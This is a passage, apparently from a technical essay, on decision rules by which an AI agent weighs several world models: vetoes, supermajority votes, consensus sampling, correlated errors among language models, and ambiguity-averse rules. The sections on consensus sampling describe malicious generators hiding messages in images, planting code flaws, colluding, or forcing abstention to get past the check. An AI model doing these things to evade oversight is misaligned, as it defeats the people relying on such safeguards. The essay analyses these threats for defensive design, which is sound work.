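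| High | Best nine | 0.61 to 0.91% | $5,910 |

The contract is the insurer's whole business, but no lives depend on it, so Roussos and colleagues set the stakes at 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. They assume that this insurer requires medium confidence for stakes between 0.6 and 0.9, so it consults five models and charges at least $5,760. Averaging all ten models gives $5,720, and doubling the average probability for safety gives $6,440. They use maxmin, but unanimity leads to the same price because declining to sell is worth 0 under every model. They made up the figures, so the example can't show whether insurers who price this way do better.

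Grouping the sets into levels also required judgement. At first the high level began with the best eight models, but the eighth came from work on a different region. Roussos and colleagues did not want a decision to depend on that model, so they moved the eight-model set down to the medium level. The high level now begins with nine models, which raises its price from $5,860 to $5,910.

They suggest adding models in order of distance from a central one if nobody trusts the scores. The agent then consults outliers only when the stakes are high. In the worst case, no model can serve as the centre, and even the full range of forecasts deserves only low confidence. A high-stakes decision must then allow for probabilities outside that range, perhaps any from 0 to 1. An agent in this position would refuse any untried action with a large possible loss.

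### Who decides how much confidence is enough

The axioms don't determine which cautiousness coefficient an agent should have. Hill argues that the choice expresses a taste rather than a belief, so experts should supply the ranking of models and policy makers should decide how much confidence each decision needs. Two people with the same ranking can disagree about a $1 billion bet because one is more willing to rely on uncertain beliefs. Roussos and colleagues would have an insurer set its level of cautiousness as company policy.

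Some choices are still worse than others. If the agent in the worked example ignored E until L reached 12,000, it would accept an action with a possible loss of 11,000, which it would refuse if it averaged over the models.

A defender of the approach could reply that posterior weights help set the function. Suppose the designer uses the β-rule and sets β to 1 − 5/L. The dropped models then have a combined weight of less than 5/L, so they contribute less than 5 to the expected loss. β is then 0.995 in case 1 and about 0.9997 in case 2, which gives the same two model sets as before.

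But if L is large enough, even a model with a weight of one in a billion enters the set. With this formula, it is certain to have a veto once L exceeds 5 billion. The confidence approach therefore prevents contrived vetoes in modest decisions but not in the largest ones. The designer could bar some models at every level of stakes, but that would bring back a fixed cut-off, which can do the most harm when the stakes are highest.

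### Contrived models that raise the stakes

As an example, Hill measures the stakes of an action by its worst possible outcome, ignoring only states of the world that don't affect the agent's preferences. A contrived model can distort this measure. Suppose the worked example also includes a model F, with a weight of one in a billion, which predicts that the action in case 1 will certainly lose 1 million. If the agent sets the stakes by the worst outcome that any model describes, F raises them from 1,000 to 1 million. The agent must then consult every model, including F, and F vetoes the action.

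Hill's 2016 paper allows other measures of the stakes, such as the expected loss from bad outcomes under a given probability distribution. Hill lists this one without discussing contrived models, but a defender could use it against them. If the agent calculates with the average of all its models, the stakes are about 0.98 in case 1 and 14.8 in case 2, and F adds only 0.001. An agent that consults every model when the stakes exceed 5 would act in case 1 and refuse in case 2. F would have to predict a loss of about 4 billion to regain its veto in case 1.

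This reply relies on a single distribution, but the agent consults several models because it doesn't fully trust any one of them. If the designer picked model A, which gives harm a probability of 0, the stakes would be zero in both cases and the agent would never consult E.

Limiting the possible loss by some means outside the models is safer. The hurricane insurer's contract caps what it can owe at $100,000, whatever the models predict. A designer could similarly cap what an agent can spend or restrict the equipment it controls. This works only if these limits cover every serious kind of harm.

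### Small decisions that add up

With the threshold at 10,000, the agent refuses the full-size action in case 2 but accepts the half-size version, which could lose 7,500 and which models A to D approve. If someone then offers the other half, the agent accepts that too, and so takes on the whole risk it had refused.

Hill discusses a similar case, in which a person might always be willing to spend $10 on a certain bet, whatever else they own, but be unable to decide whether to spend $10,000 on a thousand such bets. The usual transitivity axiom forbids this combination, but Hill considers it reasonable and weakens the axiom to permit it. In Hill's defence, the person never prefers one option to a second, the second to a third and the third to the first. They only lack a preference in some cases where transitivity requires one. This answers the charge of incoherence, but it doesn't stop the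 person from buying a thousand bets one at a time.

A defender could add that the agent need not measure each action's stakes separately. Hill's framework lets the stakes depend on the context or the status quo, so a designer could include the losses the agent has already risked. After the agent accepts the first half, the second would bring the total possible loss to 15,000, and E would veto it. But the agent would still have taken the first half, which has an expected value of about −2.4 averaged over all five models.

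Measuring the stakes by the ratio of possible loss to possible gain would remove the advantage of splitting, because each half has the same ratio as the whole. But the governor's two bets also have the same ratio, so the agent would again have to accept both or refuse both.

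## Supermajority rules and duplicated models

Once the stakes are high enough, an agent using Hill's confidence approach consults every model, and each model again has a full veto. A supermajority rule limits the veto whatever the stakes, by letting most of the models outvote the rest.

A supermajority rule can measure support by head count or by posterior weight. Under a head-count rule, the agent acts if at least a fixed share of its models give the action a higher expected value than the default. Under a weight-based rule, the models that do so must together hold at least a fixed share of the posterior weight. If the required share is 100 percent, both rules require unanimity.

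In the worked example, four of the five models approve the action, and they hold 99.9 percent of the weight. An agent that requires approval from 80 percent of the models, or from models holding 99 percent of the weight, therefore accepts the action in both cases. Neither rule takes account of the size of the expected loss under model E. In case 2, the agent accepts an action that it would refuse if it averaged over all five models. Trimming E led to the same result, because requiring four approvals out of five is the same as ignoring the lowest of the five values and requiring unanimity among the rest.

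A weight-based supermajority is also more permissive than the β-rule with the same threshold. If every model in the β-set approves an action, the approving models hold more than β of the weight, so the action passes the vote too. But an action can pass the vote and fail the β-rule. Suppose both thresholds are 0.95 and only D objects. D is in the β-set, so its objection blocks the action under the β-rule, but the other models hold 95.1 percent of the weight, so the action passes the vote.

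The designer keeps a weaker guarantee for a single action. If the weights are accurate probabilities, a 99 percent requirement leaves at most a 1 percent chance that the true model is among those outvoted. The soft certificate that Akewar and Ranjan suggest for SafeCommit also depends on accurate weights.

### Ten models and ten actions

This weaker guarantee fails over a series of actions. Suppose an agent has ten equally weighted models and ten possible actions. Model 1 alone predicts that action 1 is catastrophic, model 2 alone predicts that action 2 is, and so on. Nine of the ten models, with 90 percent of the total weight, predict that any given action is safe, so an agent that requires 90 percent agreement takes all ten actions. Whichever model is true, exactly one of those actions is catastrophic. An agent that requires unanimity takes none of the actions.

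With the payoffs from case 1, a catastrophic action loses 1,000 and each of the others gains 10. The ten actions together are therefore worth 90 − 1,000 = −910 under every model, yet the agent takes them all because each passes the vote separately. A stricter requirement only makes the series longer. At 99.9 percent, a thousand models and a thousand actions again lead to exactly one catastrophe. The other 999 actions gain 9,990, so this longer package would have a negative value under every model only if the catastrophe lost more than that, as it would in case 2.

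The example assumes that results arrive too late to affect the next decision. If the agent learned at once that action 1 was harmless, it would drop model 1, and only eight of the nine remaining models would support action 2. For harms that appear slowly, the vote could cover everything the agent has done so far plus the proposed action. After action 1, the package of actions 1 and 2 is worth −990 under models 1 and 2 and 20 under the other eight. Support falls to 80 percent, so the agent stops after one action, which carried a 10 percent risk of catastrophe.

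### Cycles and sets of weights

A vote can also rank options in a circle. Unanimity can't, because if every model ranks X above Y and Y above Z, every model ranks X above Z. Suppose three models value three options like this:

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Model 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Model 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |

Two of the three models rank X above Y, two rank Y above Z, and two rank Z above X. If the agent's default is whatever it is doing now, and it requires a two-thirds majority to switch, it will switch from Y to X, from X to Z, and from Z back to Y. If each switch reduces value by 0.1 under all three models, the agent returns to Y having wasted 0.3 under each of them.

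A higher requirement rules out short cycles. If the required share of models is above (n − 1)/n, no cycle of n options is possible. Each step would fail under fewer than 1/n of the models, so all n steps would pass under at least one model, but a single model's ranking can't be circular. At 90 percent, a cycle needs at least ten options. Comparing every option with one fixed default prevents cycles altogether, but the agent then needs another rule to choose among the options that pass.

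Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, combine opinions in a way that ranks every pair of options without cycles. In their setting, a decision maker consults experts who share the decision maker's utilities. Everyone has a set of models and uses maxmin. A natural condition is that the decision maker should agree with the experts whenever they all agree with one another. The paper proves that this condition holds exactly when there is some set of weightings of the experts, and the decision maker values each option at

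the lowest weighted average of the experts' valuations, over all the weightings in the set.

The set of weightings determines how much power a lone pessimist has. Suppose A to E are five experts with one model each. If the set contains every possible weighting, the lowest average puts all the weight on the most pessimistic expert, so E keeps its veto. If it contains only one weighting, the agent uses that weighted average. Now suppose E's weight can be anything from 0 to 0.5 percent, while the others keep their relative weights. The action is then worth 5.4 in case 1 and −59 in case 2, so the agent takes it only in case 1. Unlike a vote, this rule responds to the size of the loss. The agent still loses the guarantee if E is true, because every weighting in the set gives E too little weight.

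*Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions* (2018) interprets the set of weightings as the decision maker's uncertainty about how much each expert's opinion is worth. It also proves that, for a decision maker who uses maxmin, using such a set is the only way to respect the experts' unanimous preferences if the value of an option may depend only on their valuations of that option. The theorem doesn't help a designer decide which weightings to allow.

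### Consensus sampling

A vote can also determine what an AI system writes or draws. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) considers a user who has several generators, such as language or image models, and suspects that some are malicious. A malicious generator might hide a message in an ordinary-looking picture or plant a security flaw in a long program. Nobody can reliably find either by inspecting the output. But the generator that hid the message usually gives that exact output a much higher probability than the others do.

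The user has k generators and chooses a number s, the number of generators assumed to be safe, without knowing which ones they are. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Pick one of the k generators at random and draw an output from it. This is the same as drawing from the average of the k distributions.
2. Find the probability that each generator gives to that output.
3. Accept the output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest of these probabilities divided by the mean of all k.
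4. If the output is rejected, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

When s = 2 and three generators give an output probabilities of 0.02, 0.10 and 0.12, the two lowest average 0.06 and all three average 0.08, so the algorithm accepts the output with probability 0.06/0.08 = 0.75. If one generator gives a planted output a probability of 0.9 and the other two give it 0.001, the algorithm accepts it about once in 300 times.

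The rule ranges from a veto to an average, depending on s. With s = k, the algorithm accepts every output, so it samples from the average. With s = 1, any generator can veto an output by giving it a probability of 0. If the algorithm also makes only one attempt, it returns each output with the lowest probability that any generator gives it. The imitator that Cohen and colleagues designed chooses its actions in exactly this way, and asks for help where the algorithm would abstain.

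Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any set of unsafe outputs, the probability of producing one is at most

R × the average risk of the s safest generators,

where a generator's risk is its own probability of producing an unsafe output. The proof is short. In each round, the algorithm produces a given output with a probability equal to the mean of the s lowest probabilities. That is no more than the mean over any s generators, including the safe ones. Adding this up over the unsafe outputs and the R rounds gives the bound. If two of three generators each have a risk of one in a million and R is 10, the overall risk is at most 1 in 100,000, whatever the third generator does. Nobody has to define which outputs are unsafe.

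The guarantee requires s safe generators, whereas a veto requires only one. Suppose s is 2, but two of the three generators collude and always produce the same planted output. The only safe generator gives that output a probability of 0, so the two lowest probabilities are 0 and 1, and the algorithm has a one-half chance of producing it in each round. Kalai and colleagues accept that their rule discards outputs that only one generator supports, even if they are better than the rest, because a lone "genius" could be the malicious generator.

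To stay safe, the algorithm sometimes abstains. It does so with probability (1 − Z)^R, where Z is the sum, over all outputs, of the mean of the s lowest probabilities. Z is large if the generators tend to give the same outputs similar probabilities. To measure this, Kalai and colleagues define the overlap of a group of generators as the sum, over all outputs, of the lowest probability that any generator in the group gives. The overlap is 1 for identical generators and 0 for generators with no outputs in common. With three generators, two of them safe with an overlap of at least 0.2, the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9^R. That is 35 percent after 10 rounds and 0.5 percent after 50, but 50 rounds also multiply the bound on risk by 50. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method can abstain less often without a higher worst-case risk.

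The output distributions of real language models may overlap very little, even if all the models are safe. Slight differences in punctuation can add up over a long text, and the overlap may shrink exponentially with length. The rule therefore suits short answers better, especially yes-or-no decisions. For longer outputs, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering the models towards a common distribution, perhaps that of a small model that is unlikely to be malicious.

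A test of consensus sampling used images for 30 prompts. Two of the three sources were ordinary, and every picture from the third contained a hidden, fictitious credit card number. Averaging the sources would return a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling with s = 2 never returned one. It abstained on 37 percent of the prompts with one round, 23 percent with two, 10 percent with three and none with four. The test was easy because the two ordinary sources were the same image model, so they overlapped completely, and all of the third source's probability was on its own picture.

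### Generators that force abstention

A malicious generator can also block answers by giving every ordinary output a probability close to 0, which lowers the mean in step 3 and causes more rejections. With s = 1, it can force the algorithm to abstain every time. With s = 2 and two identical safe generators, it can reduce the chance of an answer in each round from 1 to 1/2.

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. After R rejections, the algorithm shortlists up to s rejected outputs, starting with those that came closest to acceptance. For each one, it drops the s lowest probabilities that generators gave it and adds up the rest, then returns the output with the largest total. At this stage, s or fewer generators can't block an output by giving it a low probability. But if R is no larger than s, every rejected output makes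 the shortlist, and a generator can promote its own output by giving it a very high probability.

The new bound on risk is

R × the average risk of the safe generators + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the probability that the final stage returns an unsafe output. The second term contains the old probability of abstaining, so what used to be silence is now a possible source of harm. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* treats this term as negligible because it shrinks as R grows. That depends on the overlap. If Z is 0.01 and R is 10, the term is still 90 percent of ρ.

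The experiments compared how often the answer came from a safe generator. The remaining answers came from unsafe generators, though not every such answer is harmful in itself:

| | From a safe generator | From an unsafe generator | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus sampling, minority unsafe | 20.4% | 7.8% | 71.8% |
| Reliable version, minority unsafe | 82.9% | 17.1% | 0% |
| Consensus sampling, unsafe generators collude | 1.5% | 15.6% | 83.0% |
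| Reliable version, unsafe generators collude | 67.9% | 32.1% | 0% |

A larger share of the reliable version's answers came from safe generators, but it gave so many more answers that the number from unsafe generators roughly doubled. An agent with a safe default misses only an opportunity when it abstains, so the original version is the better choice for it. The reliable version makes sense where abstaining does harm.

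### Copies of A and copies of E

Voting has another weakness, which is that the result depends on how many times each model appears in the set. Under unanimity, a copy approves and objects to exactly the same actions as the original, so it changes nothing. A head count can go either way:

| Model set | Support for the action | If 75% is required | If 90% is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to E | 4 of 5 (80%) | Accepts | Refuses |
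| A to E and one more copy of E | 4 of 6 (67%) | Refuses | Refuses |
| A to E and five more copies of A | 9 of 10 (90%) | Accepts | Accepts |

The verdicts are the same in case 1 and case 2, and no new evidence has arrived in any row. Whoever supplies the models can therefore decide the vote, and a designer might do so accidentally by including several versions of the same simulator. Unlike under unanimity, enough copies of a malign model can also get a harmful action approved when every sound model opposes it.

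Consensus sampling has the same problem. Suppose models A to D always choose "act" and E always chooses "wait". With s = 2, the algorithm acts with probability one half in each round, so it almost certainly acts within ten rounds. Adding a second copy of E restores the veto, because the two lowest probabilities for "act" are then both 0 and the algorithm never acts.

Copying a model doesn't affect a weight-based vote if the copies share the original's weight. But copies can change the result if each has a full weight of its own, as it would if the designer gave every model on the list the same prior weight. Eleven copies of E would then hold about 1.1 percent of the total weight, so the other models could not meet a 99 percent requirement without them.

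Merging models is the reverse of copying them. SafeCommit merges worlds that agree on which actions are safe. Under unanimity this never changes the result, because one objector blocks an action just as a hundred would. Under a head count, merging A to D would leave one model in favour and one against, and support would fall from 80 to 50 percent. To preserve the original support, the merged model would have to keep all four votes, or 99.9 percent of the weight if votes are weighted. In the ten-action example, no two models agree about every action, so none can be merged.

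### Families of climate models

If designers could recognise every copy of a model, they could give the copies one vote between them. But real models are rarely exact copies, and may share some parts and differ in others.

The best-documented case of duplicated models is in climate modelling. *Climate Model Code Genealogy and its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2023) traces 167 models through their shared code to 12 main families. Summarising this work, the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024) reports that the three largest families make up about 70 percent of CMIP6, the collection that contained the hot models, compared with 52 percent of the previous generation. One remedy is to give the oldest ancestors equal weight and divide each ancestor's weight among its descendants. This lowers the average climate sensitivity of CMIP6 by about 0.25°C,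 mainly because two large families contributed many of the more sensitive models.

Merrifield, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Climate model Selection by Independence, Performance, and Spread*, instead grouped models into families by how similar their maps of average temperature and air pressure from 1905 to 2005 were. The 37 named models in CMIP6 fell into 19 families. They then gave each family, rather than each model, one vote by drawing one member of each family at random, 10,000 times. The median climate sensitivity fell by 0.43°C, to 3.44°C. The 95th percentile stayed at about 5.4°C, because at least two of the 19 models drawn always had a sensitivity above 5°C.

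Clustering thus moved the middle of the range, which matters for a vote, but barely changed the top, which matters for a veto. If only one model in a family predicts disaster, though, choosing the family's representative at random may still exclude that prediction.

The two methods sometimes disagree about which models are related. Merrifield and colleagues found that two Japanese models with the same atmospheric component produced quite different maps, while a group of French models looked alike even though their similarity couldn't be traced to a shared atmospheric component. The two largest families by ancestry also contain models with widely varying climate sensitivities, because each modelling centre tunes the shared code differently. The threshold for counting models as related is partly a matter of judgement; Merrifield and colleagues call theirs subjective and chose it partly to avoid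 grouping most of CMIP6 into one family.

Researchers can also give a model less weight the more closely it resembles the others. *Estimating Climate Sensitivity Using Bayesian Model Averaging for CMIP Models* (2026) describes these independence weights. Some versions are based only on comparing simulations of the past, while others also use projections of the future.

That choice can decide the vote when an agent considers an untried action. Suppose again that E is a copy of A with an added clause about this action. The two models make identical predictions about the past, so a designer who clusters by past predictions puts them in one family. If a randomly chosen member determines the family's vote, the action has unanimous support half the time and 75 percent support the other half. If the designer clusters by predictions about the untried action, A to D form one group and E forms another.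 Support is then 50 percent, and the action is rejected under any supermajority rule.

Comparing models on the past therefore tends to reduce the influence of a contrived model, along with that of a correct one that differs from its relatives only in foreseeing the danger. Comparing their predictions of the future gives both more influence, and also penalises models that agree because they are right. Merrifield and colleagues mention this worry about an early version of their method, in which models would have seemed less independent as they improved and converged on the truth.

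### AI models that make the same mistakes

The usual argument for letting a majority overrule a dissenter comes from the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independent and each is right more often than not, the accuracy of a majority vote rises toward certainty as the number of voters grows. Suppose each of five models approves one in ten harmful actions. Four or more of them will approve the same harmful action about once in 2,200 times if their errors are independent, but once in ten times if they always make the same errors.

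Researchers ran into this problem in 2023 with reward models, which predict how highly people would rate an AI system's answers. A system trained to please one reward model learns to exploit its flaws, so developers combined several. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that combining them helped, and helped more when the reward models had been trained separately from the start. Some exploits still worked because every reward model made the same kind of error.

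Language models from different companies also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, while the errors of human forecasters typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3.

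One way to express this is to ask how many independent votes a panel is worth. If k voters' errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged how the two sentences in each pair were related, and the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation, r, was 0.39, so the nine models supplied about 2.2 effective votes. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise that figure above 1/r, or about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that 32 models supplied only about two effective votes by this measure.

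The most accurate models may be the least independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right about 92 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent votes. A panel of ten weaker models had a correlation of 0.21 and provided as much as 3.5. This effective number of votes measures how much independent evidence a panel provides, not how accurate it is, and the three strong models still reached a more accurate majority verdict.

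Shared errors can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so an agent that answered only when all 15 agreed would have been wrong on at most 1.6 percent of them, though it would have left many unanswered.

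In Kohli's data, a majority vote got 280 of 1,000 questions wrong. All nine models agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on about 29 of those. Requiring unanimity thus removed about nine-tenths of the errors but meant declining 681 questions. If the models had been independent, their unanimous answers would have been right 99.99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 90.9 percent, because the models sometimes all made the same mistake, which a veto cannot catch.

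### Correcting for shared errors

Better counting does little to solve the problem, because reweighting votes can't add an objection that none of the models raised. Kohli tried giving more weight to accurate models, and also tried a standard method for estimating each voter's error rates. These methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, even when they had access to the correct answers.

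Changing the members helps more. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two strong but redundant members with much lower-ranked models. Their measure of diversity rose by 25 to 56 percent, and accuracy rose slightly. *SLMJury* (2026) illustrates how little a panel of similar strong models adds. The best of its ten three-member juries beat the best single judge by 0.06 percentage points. *SLMJury* notes that designers could look for models with different weaknesses, but they would need to know which cases each model gets wrong.

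Hossain and colleagues tested a discount for redundant agreement. A verdict's score is the number of models that support it divided by the square root of the sum of all the correlations among their errors, counting each model's correlation with itself as 1. Four independent supporters score 4/√4 = 2. Four exact copies score 4/√16 = 1, the same as a single model. The researchers kept the verdicts with the highest scores.

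This discount works well if most of the models fail on the same cases, but less well if the errors are concentrated in a small group, such as models that favour whichever answer comes first. The average correlation can then fall even while the majority becomes less reliable, and it is better to count only the supporters outside the vulnerable group. No fixed rule that Hossain and colleagues tested, including a 75 percent supermajority, was best in both situations. They recommend choosing a rule using a small set of cases whose right answers people have established. When they did this on eight collections of factual claims, the procedure led to an ordinary majority vote every time.

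An agent has no past cases of an untried action, so it can only measure how often its models have failed together on familiar tasks. Model A and a copy of A with an added clause have identical records on those tasks. Their errors therefore have a correlation of 1 until the agent acts, whether the clause is nonsense or the only correct warning in the set.

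## Alpha-maxmin and smooth ambiguity preferences

An agent that takes a vote among its models ignores how large a loss the outvoted models predict. Economists have developed two rules that respond to the size of the loss and still let other models outweigh a lone objector. Alpha-maxmin combines the values from the best and worst models. Smooth ambiguity preferences use all the models, but bad values count for more than good ones. ("Ambiguity" is the economists' word for uncertainty about which model is right.)

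### Alpha-maxmin

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested alpha-maxmin in 1951, and Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2004), in *Differentiating ambiguity and ambiguity attitude*, gave axioms for a version of it. The agent values an action at

a × (lowest expected value in the set) + (1 − a) × (highest expected value in the set),

where a, the pessimism weight, lies between 0 and 1. If a is 1, this is maxmin.

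In the worked example, model E gives the lowest value and model A gives the highest, which is 10 in both cases. The agent acts in case 1 only if a is below 10/909 (about 0.011), and in case 2 only if a is below 10/13,509 (about 0.0007). E's veto therefore holds unless the agent is almost completely optimistic.

Such optimism has the odd result that the agent treats the same harm as unlikely in one choice and likely in another. With a = 0.01, it accepts the action in case 1 as if the probability of harm were 0.9 percent. But it would assign a value of 0.89 to a bet that pays 1 if the action causes harm, as if that probability were 89 percent, because E is the most favourable model for the bet.

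The agent also ignores posterior weights. With a = 0.01, it would still act in case 1 even if models B, C and D all made the same prediction as E. A contrived model can also get an action approved, whereas under unanimity it can only block one. Suppose a is 0.99, and a model with a weight of one in a billion predicts that the action in case 1 will gain 100,000. The action is worth 0.01 × 100,000 − 0.99 × 899, or about 110, so the agent takes it.

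Some protection remains, because if the agent acts, no model in the set predicts an expected loss greater than (1 − a)/a times the highest expected gain. When gains can't exceed 10, the limit on the loss is 10 if a is 0.5, and 990 if a is 0.01. But the designer has to cap the gains by some means outside the models.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, object that looking only at extremes wastes information. In their example, four models give these expected values to two actions:

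| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 1.6 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Second action | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 3.4 |

The first action's value depends less on which model is right than the second's does. An agent using alpha-maxmin is indifferent between the two actions for any alpha, because they have the same best value and the same worst value.

### Smooth ambiguity preferences

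Klibanoff and colleagues proposed an alternative in the same paper, whose final version appeared in 2005. The agent calculates the action's expected value under each model, applies a function φ to each value, and averages the results using the models' weights. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary averaging. If φ flattens as values rise, a value below the average lowers the result more than a value equally far above it raises the result, so the agent dislikes disagreement between its models.

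A convenient choice is φ(x) = −exp(−λx), where λ measures ambiguity aversion. The default is worth 0 under every model, so the agent acts if and only if

Σ w_m exp(−λV_m) < 1,

where w_m is the weight of model m and V_m is the action's expected value under it.

Klibanoff and colleagues prove that only linear and exponential functions ensure that adding the same amount to both options never changes the agent's choice. A logarithm lacks this property. Suppose event X has a probability of 0.18 under two equally weighted models, while event Y has a probability of 0.1 under one and 0.3 under the other. An agent that uses a logarithm prefers a bet that pays 1 if X occurs to a bet that pays 1 if Y occurs. If a guaranteed 50 is added to both bets, the agent switches to the bet on Y.

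The table shows the certain payoff that the agent considers as good as the action:

| λ | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 9.01 | −4.78 |
| 0.001 | 8.44 | −6,593 |
| 0.004 | 0.85 | −11,772 |
| 0.005 | −7.9 | −12,117 |
| 0.1 | −830 | −13,430 |
| Very large | −899 | −13,499 |

In case 1, the agent switches from accepting to refusing when λ reaches about 0.0041. In case 2, it refuses at every λ.

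The first row is ordinary averaging, because when λ is tiny, exp(−λV) is almost exactly 1 − λV, so the weighted sum is below 1 only if the average value is above 0. The last row is maxmin, because as λ grows, the term for the worst model with positive weight dominates the sum, however small that weight is.

Between these limits, the rule is at least as cautious as averaging and at most as cautious as unanimity. An average of exponentials is at least as large as the exponential of the average, so if an action's average value is negative, the sum exceeds 1 and the agent refuses. This is why it always refuses in case 2. If every model gives the action a positive value, every exponential is below 1 and the agent acts. Trimming and supermajority rules can be less cautious than averaging, as in case 2.

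Hansen and Sargent show that the same formula describes an agent that averages over its models but doubts the weights. The agent picks the weights that minimize the sum of the average value and a penalty for relative entropy. These weights tilt towards the models that predict bad results. The penalty limits the tilt, but less so when λ is larger. In case 1 with λ = 0.004, the tilt raises E's weight from 0.1 to 3.7 percent.

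An agent with smooth preferences may also scale an action down instead of refusing it. With λ = 0.004, the best size for the action in case 1 is about two-thirds of the full version, and scaling it down to that size raises its value from 0.85 to about 4. Under averaging, maxmin or alpha-maxmin, value is proportional to size, so an agent that accepts the action always wants the full version.

Klibanoff and colleagues give an investment example in which one asset returns 15 percent for certain and another either doubles the investor's money or leaves it unchanged. The chance of doubling is 1/4 under one model and 3/4 under another. For a given level of risk aversion, raising the coefficient of ambiguity aversion from 0 to 200 increases the share of money the investor puts in the safe asset from 13 to 68 percent.

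Small decisions can again add up. If someone offers the agent the remaining third of the action in case 1 as a separate decision, the agent accepts it unless it counts the risk it has already taken.

### How large a loss the agent can accept

The agent keeps a weaker form of the safety guarantee. When it acts, the weighted exponentials add up to less than 1. None of them is negative, so each must be below 1 by itself. For a model with weight w that predicts an expected loss ℓ, this means w exp(λℓ) < 1, or

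ℓ < ln(1/w)/λ.

The table compares this limit with those for averaging and unanimity, assuming that the other models predict a gain of 10:

| Weight of the objecting model | Averaging | Smooth, λ = 0.004 | Unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 9,990 | 1,727 | 0 |
| One in a million | About 10 million | 3,454 | 0 |
| One in a billion | About 10 billion | 5,181 | 0 |

An averaging agent tolerates a loss that grows in proportion to 1/w, where w is the weight on the objecting model. Under the smooth rule, dividing w by a thousand raises the limit on the tolerated loss by only 1,727. The actual cut-off is below this limit because the other models' terms use up much of the sum. For E in case 1, the cut-off is about 921.

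The limit applies to the true model if that model is in the set. As the martingale argument for posterior weights showed, the true model's weight has at most a probability δ of ever falling below δ times its prior weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no action the agent ever takes has an expected loss above

ln(1/(δ × prior weight))/λ

under the true model. With δ = 0.01, λ = 0.004 and a prior weight of 0.001, this is 2,878. If the real prior weight is 100 times smaller than the designer thought, the limit rises to 4,029. The same mistake can void the guarantee of an agent that uses the α-rule. But the smooth rule limits the loss only for each action separately, so an agent that acts often can lose far more.

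The slow growth of the limit also lets contrived models keep a veto at very low weights. Suppose the only model that blocks the action in case 2 is a contrived one that assigns probability 1 to harm. With λ = 0.004, it keeps its veto until its weight falls below about 3 × 10⁻²⁸. If each extra bit halves a model's weight, and the original model has nearly all the weight, the contrived model's arbitrary clause must be about 92 bits long for its weight to fall that low. With an averaging agent, 11 bits are enough to end the veto. Lowering λ to 0.001 reduces the 92 bits to 29 but makes the limit on the loss four times as high.

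As in a weight-based vote, copies of a model do not change the result if they share its weight.

### A single number hides disagreement

With λ = 0.004, the action in case 1 has a value of 0.85, and it would have the same value if all five models assigned it 0.85. The number alone doesn't distinguish an action with a small, uncontroversial benefit from one that offers a larger benefit but ends in disaster under one of the models. Under unanimity, the agent leaves the second action unranked and can treat this as a reason to ask a person.

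According to Hill (2018) in *Decision under Uncertainty*, some philosophers think there is no further guidance when unanimity gives no answer. Others suggest keeping the status quo, postponing the decision or choosing at random.

An agent can also combine unanimity with a rule that ranks all options. In *Objective rationality foundations for (dynamic) α-MEU*, Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2021) study a decision maker who uses unanimity to identify uncontroversial choices, and alpha-maxmin over the same models when forced to choose. A designer could similarly have an agent ask for help whenever its models disagree, and use the smooth rule only if nobody answers. The agent would then ask for help as often as one that requires unanimity, so contrived models would still prompt questions.

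### Epstein's two experiments

Klibanoff and colleagues see the smooth model's separation of beliefs from attitudes as a major advantage. The weights describe what the agent believes, and φ describes how much it dislikes ambiguity. If they are separate, a designer could choose λ by studying simple decisions and then use it in important ones. Epstein (2010) argues in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference* that nothing justifies reusing λ this way.

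Epstein's first thought experiment extends one by Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds three balls. One is red, and each of the other two is blue or green. People tend to prefer a bet on red to a bet on blue, but also prefer a bet on "blue or green" to one on "red or green". In both cases, they choose the bet whose odds they know.

Epstein adds a second urn, in which a third of the balls are labelled r and the rest b or g in unknown proportions. A ball drawn from it determines the contents of the first urn: one ball of each colour for r, one red and two blue for b, or one red and two green for g. People know even less about the second urn than about the first, so they should show the same pattern when betting on its labels. But if each label corresponds to a model, the pattern cannot occur under the smooth rule, because the agent treats bets on which model is right as ordinary risks.

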